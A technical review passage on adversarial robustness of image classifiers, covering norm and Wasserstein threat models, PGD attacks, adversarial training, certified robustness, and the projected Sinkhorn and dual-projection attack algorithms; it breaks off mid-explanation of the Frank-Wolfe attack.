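# Certified robustness against Wasserstein-bounded adversarial attacks, compared with empirical defences

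## Adversarial examples, empirical defences and certificates

A machine-learning classifier is certifiably robust on a given input if its output provably stays the same under every change to that input below a stated size. Researchers developed such proofs in response to adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a classifier misclassify it. Most of the proofs measure a change by how much the individual pixel values differ. A smaller line of work, most of it from 2019 to 2023, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much mass (for an image, pixel intensity) must be moved, and how far, at minimum, to turn one input into another. In *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019), Levine and Feizi presented what was, to their knowledge, the first certified defence against attacks bounded in that distance. An empirical defence has no such proof and is supported only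 by the fact that known attacks fail against it.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. An image input is a list of numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to lower the loss, a number that is small when the right class gets a high score and large otherwise. Much of the research uses two small image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes), and a much larger one, ImageNet.

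Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a change that people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described such inputs as ordinary examples plus a small but intentionally worst-case perturbation, and gave a fast way to make them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with the familiar example of a network that recognises a picture of a panda but misclassifies a second picture that looks identical to people.

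### Threat models and norms

Attacks and defences both need a definition of a "small" change. A threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make, and its radius is the size of that set, measured in a chosen distance. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this set the starting point for both attack and defence. Researchers usually also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and every weight.

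The usual distances are norms, which turn a list of pixel changes into a single number. For example, an attacker might alter a three-pixel image with values from 0 to 255 by raising the first pixel by 3, lowering the second by 4 and leaving the third alone. The change is then the vector (3, −4, 0).

| Norm | Rule | Size of (3, −4, 0) | Allowed region for two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | add up the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | diamond |
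| L2 | square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 | circle |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 4 | square |

With a radius of 5, an L2 or L-infinity attacker can make this change, but an L1 attacker cannot. The same radius therefore allows different changes in different norms, and the difference grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who may move each of them by 2/255 can produce a change with an L2 size of about 0.43, 55 times the L-infinity radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 radius of 1.0 on ImageNet is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

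A radius can also be too large to make sense. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the results apart. Norms also let each pixel change independently of its neighbours, whereas real distortions, blurs and shifts do not. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to consider alternatives to norms.

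### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack within a norm bound is projected gradient descent (PGD). Unlike training, it keeps the weights fixed and changes the input in the direction that increases the loss.

1. Gradient step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves the input a short way in that direction.
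2. Projection. If the new input lies outside the allowed set, the attacker replaces it with the nearest point inside.
3. Repeat. The attacker does the same again from the new point, for a fixed number of rounds.

For the L-infinity norm Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ the input after $t$ rounds, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, $S$ the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ the projection. The sign function makes every pixel move by the same amount, up or down. If a pixel starts at 0.50, the radius is 0.03 and the step is 0.02, the first step takes the pixel to 0.52. A second step in the same direction would take it to 0.54, but projection pulls it back to 0.53. An L2 attacker divides the gradient by its length instead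 of taking signs, and projects onto an L2 ball. Changing the threat model therefore requires a new projection and perhaps a new step, but the loop stays the same.

Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over allowed changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

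The maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on a given input. The minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked input. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current weights and updates the weights on the attacked copies. It then generates new attacks for the next batch because the weights have changed.

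Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), at a large radius, the network overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Training with PGD worked far better. An undefended MNIST network scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, while the PGD-trained network scored 98.8% and 95.6%.

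Those figures depend on how thoroughly the attack searches for adversarial examples, though. The same defended MNIST network scored 93.2% under 40 rounds of PGD and 89.3% under 100 rounds with 20 random starting points. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images. At a radius of 8/255, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven rounds of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to doubt that a still better search would push the figure much lower. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. But they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their min-max formula gives a guarantee only if the loss is small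 for *all* allowed changes, and PGD checks only the ones it visits.

Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many heuristic defences, and that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing. For example, Hu and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier adversarially trained against Wasserstein-bounded attacks. At the same radius, the classifier scored 94% under the older attack and 39% under their own.

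### What a certificate states

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. For a classifier $g$, an input $x$, a distance $d$ and a radius $r$, it establishes that

$$g(x') = g(x)\quad \text{for every allowed } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le r.$$

A certificate is a proof that, for a given input and radius $r$, no allowed change alters the prediction. It covers every method of attack, including those not yet invented, because it applies to every allowed input, however an attacker might find it. The certified radius of a prediction is the largest $r$ for which the proof succeeds.

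That radius is often smaller than the true distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Exact methods decide whether an input has a class-changing alteration, but this problem is NP-complete, so in practice they only work on fairly small networks. Conservative methods are faster, but they either prove stability or return nothing. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in their survey *SoK* that a missing certificate is therefore ambiguous, because the input may be vulnerable or the method may be too loose to prove that it is safe. Some certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. Randomized smoothing classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and estimates that vote by sampling. Cohen and colleagues capped the chance of returning too large a radius at 0.1%.

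A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction, but it does not establish that the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that outputs the same class with the same confidence for every input. Every input gets a certificate because the prediction never changes, yet the classifier is useless. They also point out that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong class, since stability around an input does not depend on where the input came from. In that case, the nearest input with a different prediction may be the original image.

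A certificate guarantees nothing beyond its radius or outside its chosen distance measure. A prediction with a certified L2 radius of 0.5 may change at 0.51 or stay the same up to 3. Rotating the image by a few degrees can change so many pixel values that the perturbation falls outside the bound. Researchers disagree about how much security remains given these limits. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater", while *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as the way out of the cycle of attack and repair.

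### Two bounds on one unknown number

A defender wants to know a classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it gets right under every allowed change. This usually cannot be computed for large networks, but attacks give an upper bound on it and certificates give a lower bound. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack, and it may be too high because the attack can miss changes that would cause an error. Certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that the prediction cannot change within the given radius. It may be too low because the proof can fail on inputs that are in fact safe.

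In a hypothetical test, a classifier labels ten inputs correctly before any attack. An attack makes it misclassify three of the ten, and a certificate covers four.

| Inputs | Attack | Certificate | True status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | fails | covers them | robust |
| 5 to 7 | fails | no proof | unknown |
| 8 to 10 | succeeds | no proof | not robust |

Attacked accuracy is seven in ten and certified accuracy is four in ten, so the true robust accuracy is between four and seven in ten. A stronger attack that also broke input 7 would lower the upper bound to six, and a tighter proof that also covered input 5 would raise the lower bound to five, but neither would change the classifier's robustness.

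*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for the same networks. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, a network trained for certification scored 79.21% on clean images, 68.39% under AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) and 65.08% certified. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between the last two figures, which are 3.31 percentage points apart. A second network with the same architecture, trained only against attacks, scored higher on the first two measures, with 88.67% on clean images and 72.41% under attack. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each. Ten inputs are a small sample, but they show how difficult this network is to verify. The second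 network may well be more robust than the first, but no available proof can confirm it.

The training methods help explain the contrast. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point the attack found, which never exceeds the true worst-case loss. Certified training also lowers an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, which produces networks that a verifier can analyse but that are somewhat less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

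Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy give upper and lower bounds on true robust accuracy only if they refer to the same classifier, test inputs, distance and radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an L-infinity attack with certified accuracy at the same numerical radius in L2, and finds the attacked figure higher in every row, by up to 30 points. The L-infinity set is larger, so a strong attack within it could have pushed accuracy below the L2 certificate without contradicting it. The paper calls the comparison a consistency check, not a proof that its certificates are sound. Even when the norms match, an attacked figure below the certified one would expose an error, but the expected order proves little, because a faulty certified figure can still be lower than the accuracy under a weak attack.

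A defender against Wasserstein-bounded attacks first chooses a bound that suits the input, then runs attacks and adversarial training within it. To certify robustness within the same bound, the defender has to use methods that researchers first developed for norms and later extended from images to time series. The defender can then compare certified and empirical robustness at the same radius to assess how much a proof adds to good performance under attack.

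## Defining a Wasserstein bound on an input

If an attacker darkens one pixel and brightens another by the same amount, the change has the same size in every ℓp norm, whether the two pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. The Wasserstein distance treats the change as brightness moved from one pixel to the other, so it grows with the distance moved. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a threat model for single images. They reasoned that a bound on moved brightness would cover familiar image changes such as scaling, rotation and translation.

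### Transport plans

The definition compares two inputs with the same total mass, so the first step is to divide each input by its own sum. An input is then a list of $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, where $x_i$ is the share of the mass at position $i$. A transport plan $\Pi$ is an $n \times n$ table whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ gives the mass that goes from position $i$ to position $j$. Mass that stays where it is appears on the diagonal. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns $x$ into $x'$:

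$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j$$

The constraints require the mass leaving each position, counting any that stays, to equal the mass originally there, and the mass arriving at each position to equal the mass $x'$ has there. $C_{ij}$ is the ground cost of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$. It is usually $C_{ij} = d(i,j)^p$, where $d$ is a distance between positions and $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance.

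Both the cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, and standard solvers can find the exact minimum. Its size makes it difficult to solve, since a plan for a 784-pixel MNIST image has 614,656 entries and one for an ImageNet photograph has billions.

Suppose an input has masses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at three positions in a row, with neighbouring positions one unit apart and $p = 1$. An attacker moves 0.1 of the mass out of the first position.

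| Destination | Changed input | Wasserstein distance | L1 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| second position | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| third position | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

The longer move costs twice as much, while the L1 norm gives 0.2 both times.

A higher order penalises long moves more. At $p = 2$, moving 0.1 straight to the third position would cost 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The lowest-cost plan instead moves 0.1 from the first position to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third, for a total of 0.2. At orders above 1, definitions also differ in their last step. Levine and Feizi leave the minimum cost as it is, whereas Hu and colleagues take its $p$-th root. At $p = 2$, moving 1% of the mass by one pixel therefore has a size of 0.01 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second. The two definitions agree at order 1, which both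 papers use for their reported results. Wong and colleagues also tried orders up to 5, which made the attacked images blockier and the radii larger but otherwise changed the attacks little. The order is 1 from here on.

### How the distance relates to norms

A bound on the Wasserstein distance also bounds the L1 change. Levine and Feizi prove that, for normalised images,

$$\|x - x'\|_1 \le 2\, W(x, x')$$

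Each unit of mass that moves lowers the value at one position by one and raises the value at another by one, so it adds at most 2 to the L1 change. It also travels at least one pixel, so it adds at least 1 to the Wasserstein distance. The factor of 2 cannot be improved, because if all the mass sits on one pixel and half of it moves to the next, the L1 change is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. The first row of the table above also meets the bound exactly, while the second is well below it.

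A proof of stability for every L1 change up to $2r$ also covers every Wasserstein change up to $r$. Levine and Feizi use this as the baseline that a certificate designed for Wasserstein changes should improve on.

In the other direction, the limit depends on the size of the image. Opposite corners of a 28 × 28 MNIST image are about 38 pixels apart in a straight line, so an L1 change of 0.2 can have a Wasserstein size from 0.1 to 3.8. A Wasserstein bound therefore allows a lot of pixel mass to move between neighbouring pixels, but only a little to move over long distances.

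Wong and colleagues illustrate the sharper contrast with L-infinity using a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right changes some pixels by the maximum amount, so its L-infinity size is maximal, but no mass travels further than one pixel. Making every pixel slightly greyer has a small L-infinity size, but mass has to travel halfway across the image. Neither threat model contains the other at the radii researchers normally use, so a defence that works for one may fail for the other.

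### What a radius means

At order 1, a radius of 0.01 lets the attacker move 1% of the image's mass by one pixel, 0.5% by two pixels or 0.1% by ten. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel on a black background produces an image at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1 from the original. Moving all the mass by one pixel gives a total of 1, and no transport plan can give less because the average position of the mass has to move by one pixel.

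Several conventions affect the number, and published results do not all share them.

The L1 and L2 ground costs differ on diagonal moves. Under L1, mass travels along rows and columns, so moving it to a diagonal neighbour costs 2. Under L2, it travels in a straight line, so the same move costs √2, about 1.41. In two dimensions the two costs never differ by more than a factor of √2, and for a signal over time they are identical. Because the L2 cost is never higher, an attacker with a given radius can do more under L2. Levine and Feizi prove their certificate for L1, but the attack of Wong and colleagues uses L2, so Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2 before comparing. A certified radius of 0.0141 under L1 becomes 0.01 under L2.

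Normalisation makes the radius a share of the image's brightness, so the same radius allows a larger absolute change in a bright photograph than in a dark one. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) keeps the original pixel values and sets the budget to a fraction of the total mass, which is equivalent. Hu and colleagues normalise but multiply the radius by the number of pixels when they report it, so their "100" on MNIST is a radius of 100/784, or about 0.13.

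For colour images, none of these papers' definitions allow mass to move between the red, green and blue channels, but they weight the channels differently. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately and add up the three distances, while Levine and Feizi scale the whole image to a total of 1. If the three channels are equally bright, moving 3% of the red mass by one pixel gives a distance of 0.03 under Hu and colleagues' definition and 0.01 under Levine and Feizi's. The gap is wider for a dim channel. If blue holds a tenth of the brightness, moving all of it by one pixel gives a distance of 1 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second. A certified radius and an attack radius for colour images are therefore comparable only after a conversion that depends on the image.

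### Two flaws in the first definition

Hu and colleagues showed that the original threat model did not fully constrain the attacker, because it compared only normalised images and so ignored total brightness. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. Normalising a dimmed image gives back the original distribution, so the Wasserstein distance between the two images is zero. Yet the classifier that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained against Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images, so under the original definition it had almost no robustness even at radius zero.

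The original attack did not exploit this gap because it rescaled each attacked image to its original total. The error was in the definition, and it matters most for certificates, because a proof has to cover everything the definition allows.

The other flaw is in the attack procedure. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and attacks within a norm bound usually enforce this by clamping, which sets any value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0 after the projection. This is safe for norms because the original pixel lies within the range, so clamping can only bring the attacked pixel closer to it. With the Wasserstein distance, the attack may end up outside the bound, because clamping destroys mass and normalising the result then changes the share of mass at every position.

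To see how the distance can grow, suppose three neighbouring pixels have values (0.5, 0.9, 0.6), which total 2, and the attacker has a radius of 0.1.

1. The attacker moves 0.2 from the first pixel to the second, giving (0.3, 1.1, 0.6). That is a tenth of the mass moved by one pixel, so it uses the budget exactly.
2. Clamping cuts the second pixel to 1.0, and the total falls to 1.9.
3. After normalisation, the first position has lost about 0.092 of the mass compared with the original, while the second has gained 0.076 and the third 0.016. The cheapest plan costs 0.076 × 1 + 0.016 × 2, or about 0.108.

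The clamped image is outside the ball and exceeds the allowed radius by 8%. When Hu and colleagues combined their stronger attack with the original projection and clamping, the images exceeded the radius by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. The earlier attack had rarely left the ball, but only because it often used less than half of the allowed radius.

Their corrected set, the constrained Wasserstein ball, is

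$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : W(x,x') \le \epsilon,\;\; \|x'\|_1 = \|x\|_1,\;\; 0 \le x' \le 1\}$$

The equal-mass condition rules out dimming the image. The set now includes the pixel-range constraint, so an attack must satisfy both this constraint and the distance bound, and its output needs no clamping afterwards.

Read literally, the correction is still incomplete for colour images. It fixes the total over all three channels, but Hu and colleagues measure the distance after normalising each channel separately. An attacker could dim red and brighten blue by the same total amount at a distance of zero, as long as every pixel stayed within the allowed range. Levine and Feizi's theorem for colour images avoids this by requiring each channel to keep its own mass. A defender who works with colour should adopt that condition too.

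Wu and colleagues encountered the clamping problem in the same year. They define the distance only for images of equal mass, so under their definition a clamped image has no distance to the original. They added a final step that moves the attacked image back to one satisfying both constraints. At a radius of 0.1, their strongest attack reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy to 42.6% before this step and to 63.4% after it. MNIST images have many fully white pixels, which exceed the maximum value if any mass is added. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.001, the figures were 25.9% and 30.3%.

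An attacked accuracy of 42.6% obtained with images outside the corrected ball is not an upper bound on robust accuracy within it. Certificates are less sensitive to the correction because adding conditions shrinks the set, so a proof that covers every equal-mass image within the radius also covers the corrected ball.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

To test whether a Wasserstein bound suits real image changes better than a norm does, Hu and colleagues measured the average distance that common changes produce. They also compared a standard classifier with one they had adversarially trained against their own Wasserstein attack. In the table, shifts are percentages of the image width, blur is the width of the Gaussian kernel in pixels, and accuracies are percentages.

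| Change | MNIST: distance | standard | Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10: distance | standard | Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| shift 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| shift 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| rotation 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
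| rotation 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| rotation 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| blur 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| blur 5 | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| blur 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Quadrupling the shift of an MNIST digit roughly quadruples the Wasserstein distance, from 1.0 to 4.2, but only doubles the L2 distance, from 5.2 to 10.3. This gives some support to the idea that the Wasserstein distance tracks movement more closely than the L2 distance does.

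The accuracies are disappointing. On MNIST, the Wasserstein-trained classifier beats the standard one in only one row, by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it is clearly better against blur, with almost double the accuracy at the smallest kernel, and somewhat better at the largest rotation. It is worse in the other six rows, including the row for unchanged images. Hu and colleagues consider blur on CIFAR-10 the only effective case.

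Part of the deficit comes from lower accuracy on unchanged images, which Wasserstein training reduced by 6.1 points on MNIST and 10.4 on CIFAR-10. Relative to its accuracy on unchanged images, the Wasserstein-trained CIFAR-10 classifier loses 13.8 points when images are rotated by 20°, while the standard one loses 30.7. But on MNIST, the same rotation lowers the trained classifier's accuracy by 13.7 points and the standard one's by 7.0, so the training did not reliably make classifiers more stable.

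The most likely explanation is the small radius. The mildest CIFAR-10 changes in the table have an average distance of 0.8. Wu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison stops at a radius of 0.005, which is 160 times smaller, or about 50 times smaller after adjusting for the different treatment of colour. A bound that small excludes all the shifts, rotations and blurs that motivated it.

Wong and colleagues make their attack faster by letting mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around each pixel, but this also limits what a model can learn from training on the attack. Hu and colleagues point out that such a window cannot represent a shift of more than two pixels. This rules out a 10% shift of an MNIST digit, which is 2.8 pixels.

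A radius large enough to include these changes would make the defender's task far harder than the changes themselves require. Hu and colleagues' MNIST classifier is still 91.2% accurate after a 5% shift, which has an average distance of 1.0. When their attack searches for the worst image within about that radius, the classifier's accuracy falls to 14%. The ball contains the shift, but also every other way of moving the same amount of mass by the same distance, and most of these look nothing like a shift.

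Hu and colleagues see two ways forward. Defences could improve until they work at larger radii, or the threat model could become narrower. In real shifts and rotations, neighbouring mass moves in similar directions, and they suggest requiring this by limiting how much the movements in a transport plan vary:

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\|j-i\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,(j-i)\Big\|^2$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are pixel positions. The quantity is zero when all the mass moves by the same amount in the same direction, as in a pure shift, and large when mass scatters. But the constraint is not convex, so it does not fit the existing optimisation method, and they leave it to future work. They recommend training on shifted and rotated images instead if a defender already knows that small shifts or rotations are the danger.

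### Bounds on the whole data distribution

Another line of research also offers certificates within a "Wasserstein ball", but the ball surrounds the distribution from which the data come. There, the mass is probability, each position is a complete labelled example, and moving mass means that some examples become more common and others rarer. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the squared L2 distance between two images as the ground cost in their experiments and do not allow labels to change. They bound the average loss on the worst distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the true one, $P_0$:

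$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\Big[\sup_{z}\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\, c(z,Z)\}\Big] + \epsilon_n(t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $c$ the ground cost and $\gamma$ the penalty per unit of cost. For each of the $n$ training examples, the method finds the altered version $z$ that maximises the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the alteration. It averages these maximum values and adds $\gamma$ times the whole budget. The last term accounts for the finite sample, and the bound holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$.

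This budget is an average, so with four images and an average budget of 1, an attacker could use 1 on each image or all 4 on one image. The certificate therefore does not give a radius within which the prediction for a particular image stays the same. The budget also measures movement between whole images, so it does not limit how pixel mass may move within one. Wong and colleagues draw the same distinction between their own work, which perturbs each example, and that of Sinha and colleagues, which perturbs the data distribution.

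Giving every image in a test set the same budget $\rho$ satisfies an average budget of $\rho$, so the worst distribution within that average budget is at least as bad as the average of the individual worst cases. Sinha and colleagues use this to put an upper bound on the average loss when each image in a given test set is attacked separately. Their bound applies to L2-bounded attacks and to loss, not to the number of images classified correctly.

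In practice, the guarantee also depends on the inner search, which is reliable only when the loss is smooth and the penalty $\gamma$ is large. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to small amounts of robustness, and for larger budgets the training method becomes a heuristic like the others. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit the finite-sample term when they plot the certificate against measured performance.

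Later certificates of this kind address changes in the data after deployment. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) randomises each input and bounds how far accuracy can fall on any data distribution within a given Wasserstein radius of the original. *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (2022) bounds the loss on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein ball defined on a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. Both bounds describe average performance over a population of inputs, so neither can certify a single image against an attacker who moves its pixel mass.

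## Attacking and adversarially training within the Wasserstein bound

PGD works within a Wasserstein bound much as it does within a norm bound, except that the projection after each gradient step is a computationally demanding optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues published an approximate solution in 2019. In 2020, Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each published a stronger attack, and both attacks broke an MNIST classifier that had seemed robust under the 2019 attack.

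### Why the projection is hard

For L-infinity and L2 balls, the projection is a simple formula. With the Wasserstein distance, merely checking whether an image is inside the ball means solving the linear program for the cheapest transport plan. The projection also has to find the nearest image that passes the check. If $x$ is the original image and $w$ the image after a gradient step, the projected image $z$ is the solution of

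$$\min_{z,\;\Pi \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j, \quad \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \le \epsilon$$

The plan $\Pi$ must move the mass of $x$ to form $z$, with a total transport cost of at most $\epsilon$. The projection still selects the nearest point in L2 distance, because the Wasserstein distance only defines the boundary of the allowed set. General-purpose solvers can solve this problem, but it has about $n^2$ unknowns for an image of $n$ pixels. Wong and colleagues ran up to 200 iterations of PGD on each MNIST image and 400 on each CIFAR-10 image, with a projection in every iteration.

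### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term, $\gamma \sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij} \log \Pi_{ij}$, to the quantity being minimised. This term is lowest when the mass spreads over many routes, and its weight $\gamma$ sets how much that matters. With the term included, the best plan always has the form

$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\lambda C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j}$$

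The algorithm therefore needs only one number $\alpha_i$ for each source pixel, one number $\beta_j$ for each destination and a single price $\lambda$ for transport. It repeats three updates until they settle:

1. Change $\alpha$ so that the mass leaving each pixel matches $x$.
2. Change $\beta$ so that the mass arriving at each pixel matches the projected image, $z = w - \gamma\beta$.
3. Raise the price $\lambda$ if the plan costs more than the radius allows, and lower it if there is budget left.

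The method is called projected Sinkhorn because its first two updates resemble the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard way to approximate Wasserstein distances. Each cycle takes on the order of $n^2$ operations. Limiting movement to a $k \times k$ window (a local transport plan) reduces this to $nk^2$. With a 5 × 5 window, a plan for an MNIST image has at most 19,600 entries instead of 614,656. On CIFAR-10, a projection typically took 30 to 40 cycles of about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images, so projection alone takes four to five minutes per batch in a full 400-round attack.

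The approximation keeps the result inside the ball, but not at the point nearest to $w$. The radius limits the plan's transport cost, and the entropy term favours plans that move mass unnecessarily. If two neighbouring pixels swap 0.1 of the mass, the plan has a transport cost of 0.2 but the image does not change. Such swaps use up part of the radius that the attacker could have used to change the image.

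The attack still worked on undefended classifiers. It reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. On MNIST, it succeeded on half the images at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1.

### A better gradient step

Hu and colleagues kept the entropy term but required every pixel to stay within its range, so images no longer need clamping, which could push them out of the Wasserstein ball. Their constrained Sinkhorn method adds one number per pixel, which is zero unless that pixel reaches its maximum value. The extra computation increased the time for an attack on the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous round's solution reduced it to 38 minutes.

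Most of the attack's extra strength came from changing the gradient step. Wong and colleagues used the sign of the gradient, which ignores how much each pixel affects the loss. Hu and colleagues changed each pixel in proportion to its gradient, as an L2 attacker does. They also took larger steps, letting a single pixel gain or lose up to 6% of the image's total mass.

They tested the two changes on the classifiers that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. Radii are multiplied by the pixel count (500 on MNIST is about 0.64 before scaling), and accuracies are percentages.

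| Attack | MNIST: 100 | 200 | 500 | CIFAR-10: 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, small sign steps | 94 | 91 | 83 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| Larger sign steps | 88 | 69 | 12 | 55 | 23 | 1 |
| Larger L2 steps | 39 | 8 | 1 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

At a scaled radius of 500, the MNIST classifier's accuracy falls from 83% to 1%, and larger steps alone account for most of the drop. At a radius of 100, the L2 step matters more. The absolute MNIST figures need some caution because Hu and colleagues probably scored a subset of the test images. They report 100% accuracy at the smallest radii, but the classifier gets only about 97% of clean digits right. This three-point difference does not affect the comparison between attacks.

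The stronger attack also needed a much smaller radius against an undefended MNIST classifier, averaging 0.135 per image compared with 0.443 for the original attack. The new constraint alone raised the average slightly, from 0.443 to 0.460, as expected, since it gives the attacker fewer images to choose from.

### Searching over the transport plan

Wu and colleagues avoided the entropy term in the projection by adjusting the transport plan directly, rather than adjusting the image and then looking for a plan that produces it. The plan determines the attacked image, in which pixel $j$ has the value $\sum_i \Pi_{ij}$. The plan has to start from the original image and stay within the budget, but the attacker no longer has to fix the destination image in advance.

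The gradient step is simple, because moving mass to pixel $j$ has the same effect on the loss wherever it came from. The projection then finds the nearest allowed plan. Only the Wasserstein bound links one source pixel to another, so the algorithm replaces the bound with a penalty on transport. For a given penalty, it finds the best destinations for each source pixel separately, by sorting. It raises the penalty if the resulting plan exceeds the bound and lowers it otherwise. Each trial halves the range in which the right penalty can lie, and about 15 trials are enough. This method, called dual projection, is exact up to a small numerical tolerance.

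Their other attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. In each round it treats the loss as a straight-line function of the plan and finds the allowed plan $\hat\Pi$ that would increase it most. It then moves part of the way there:

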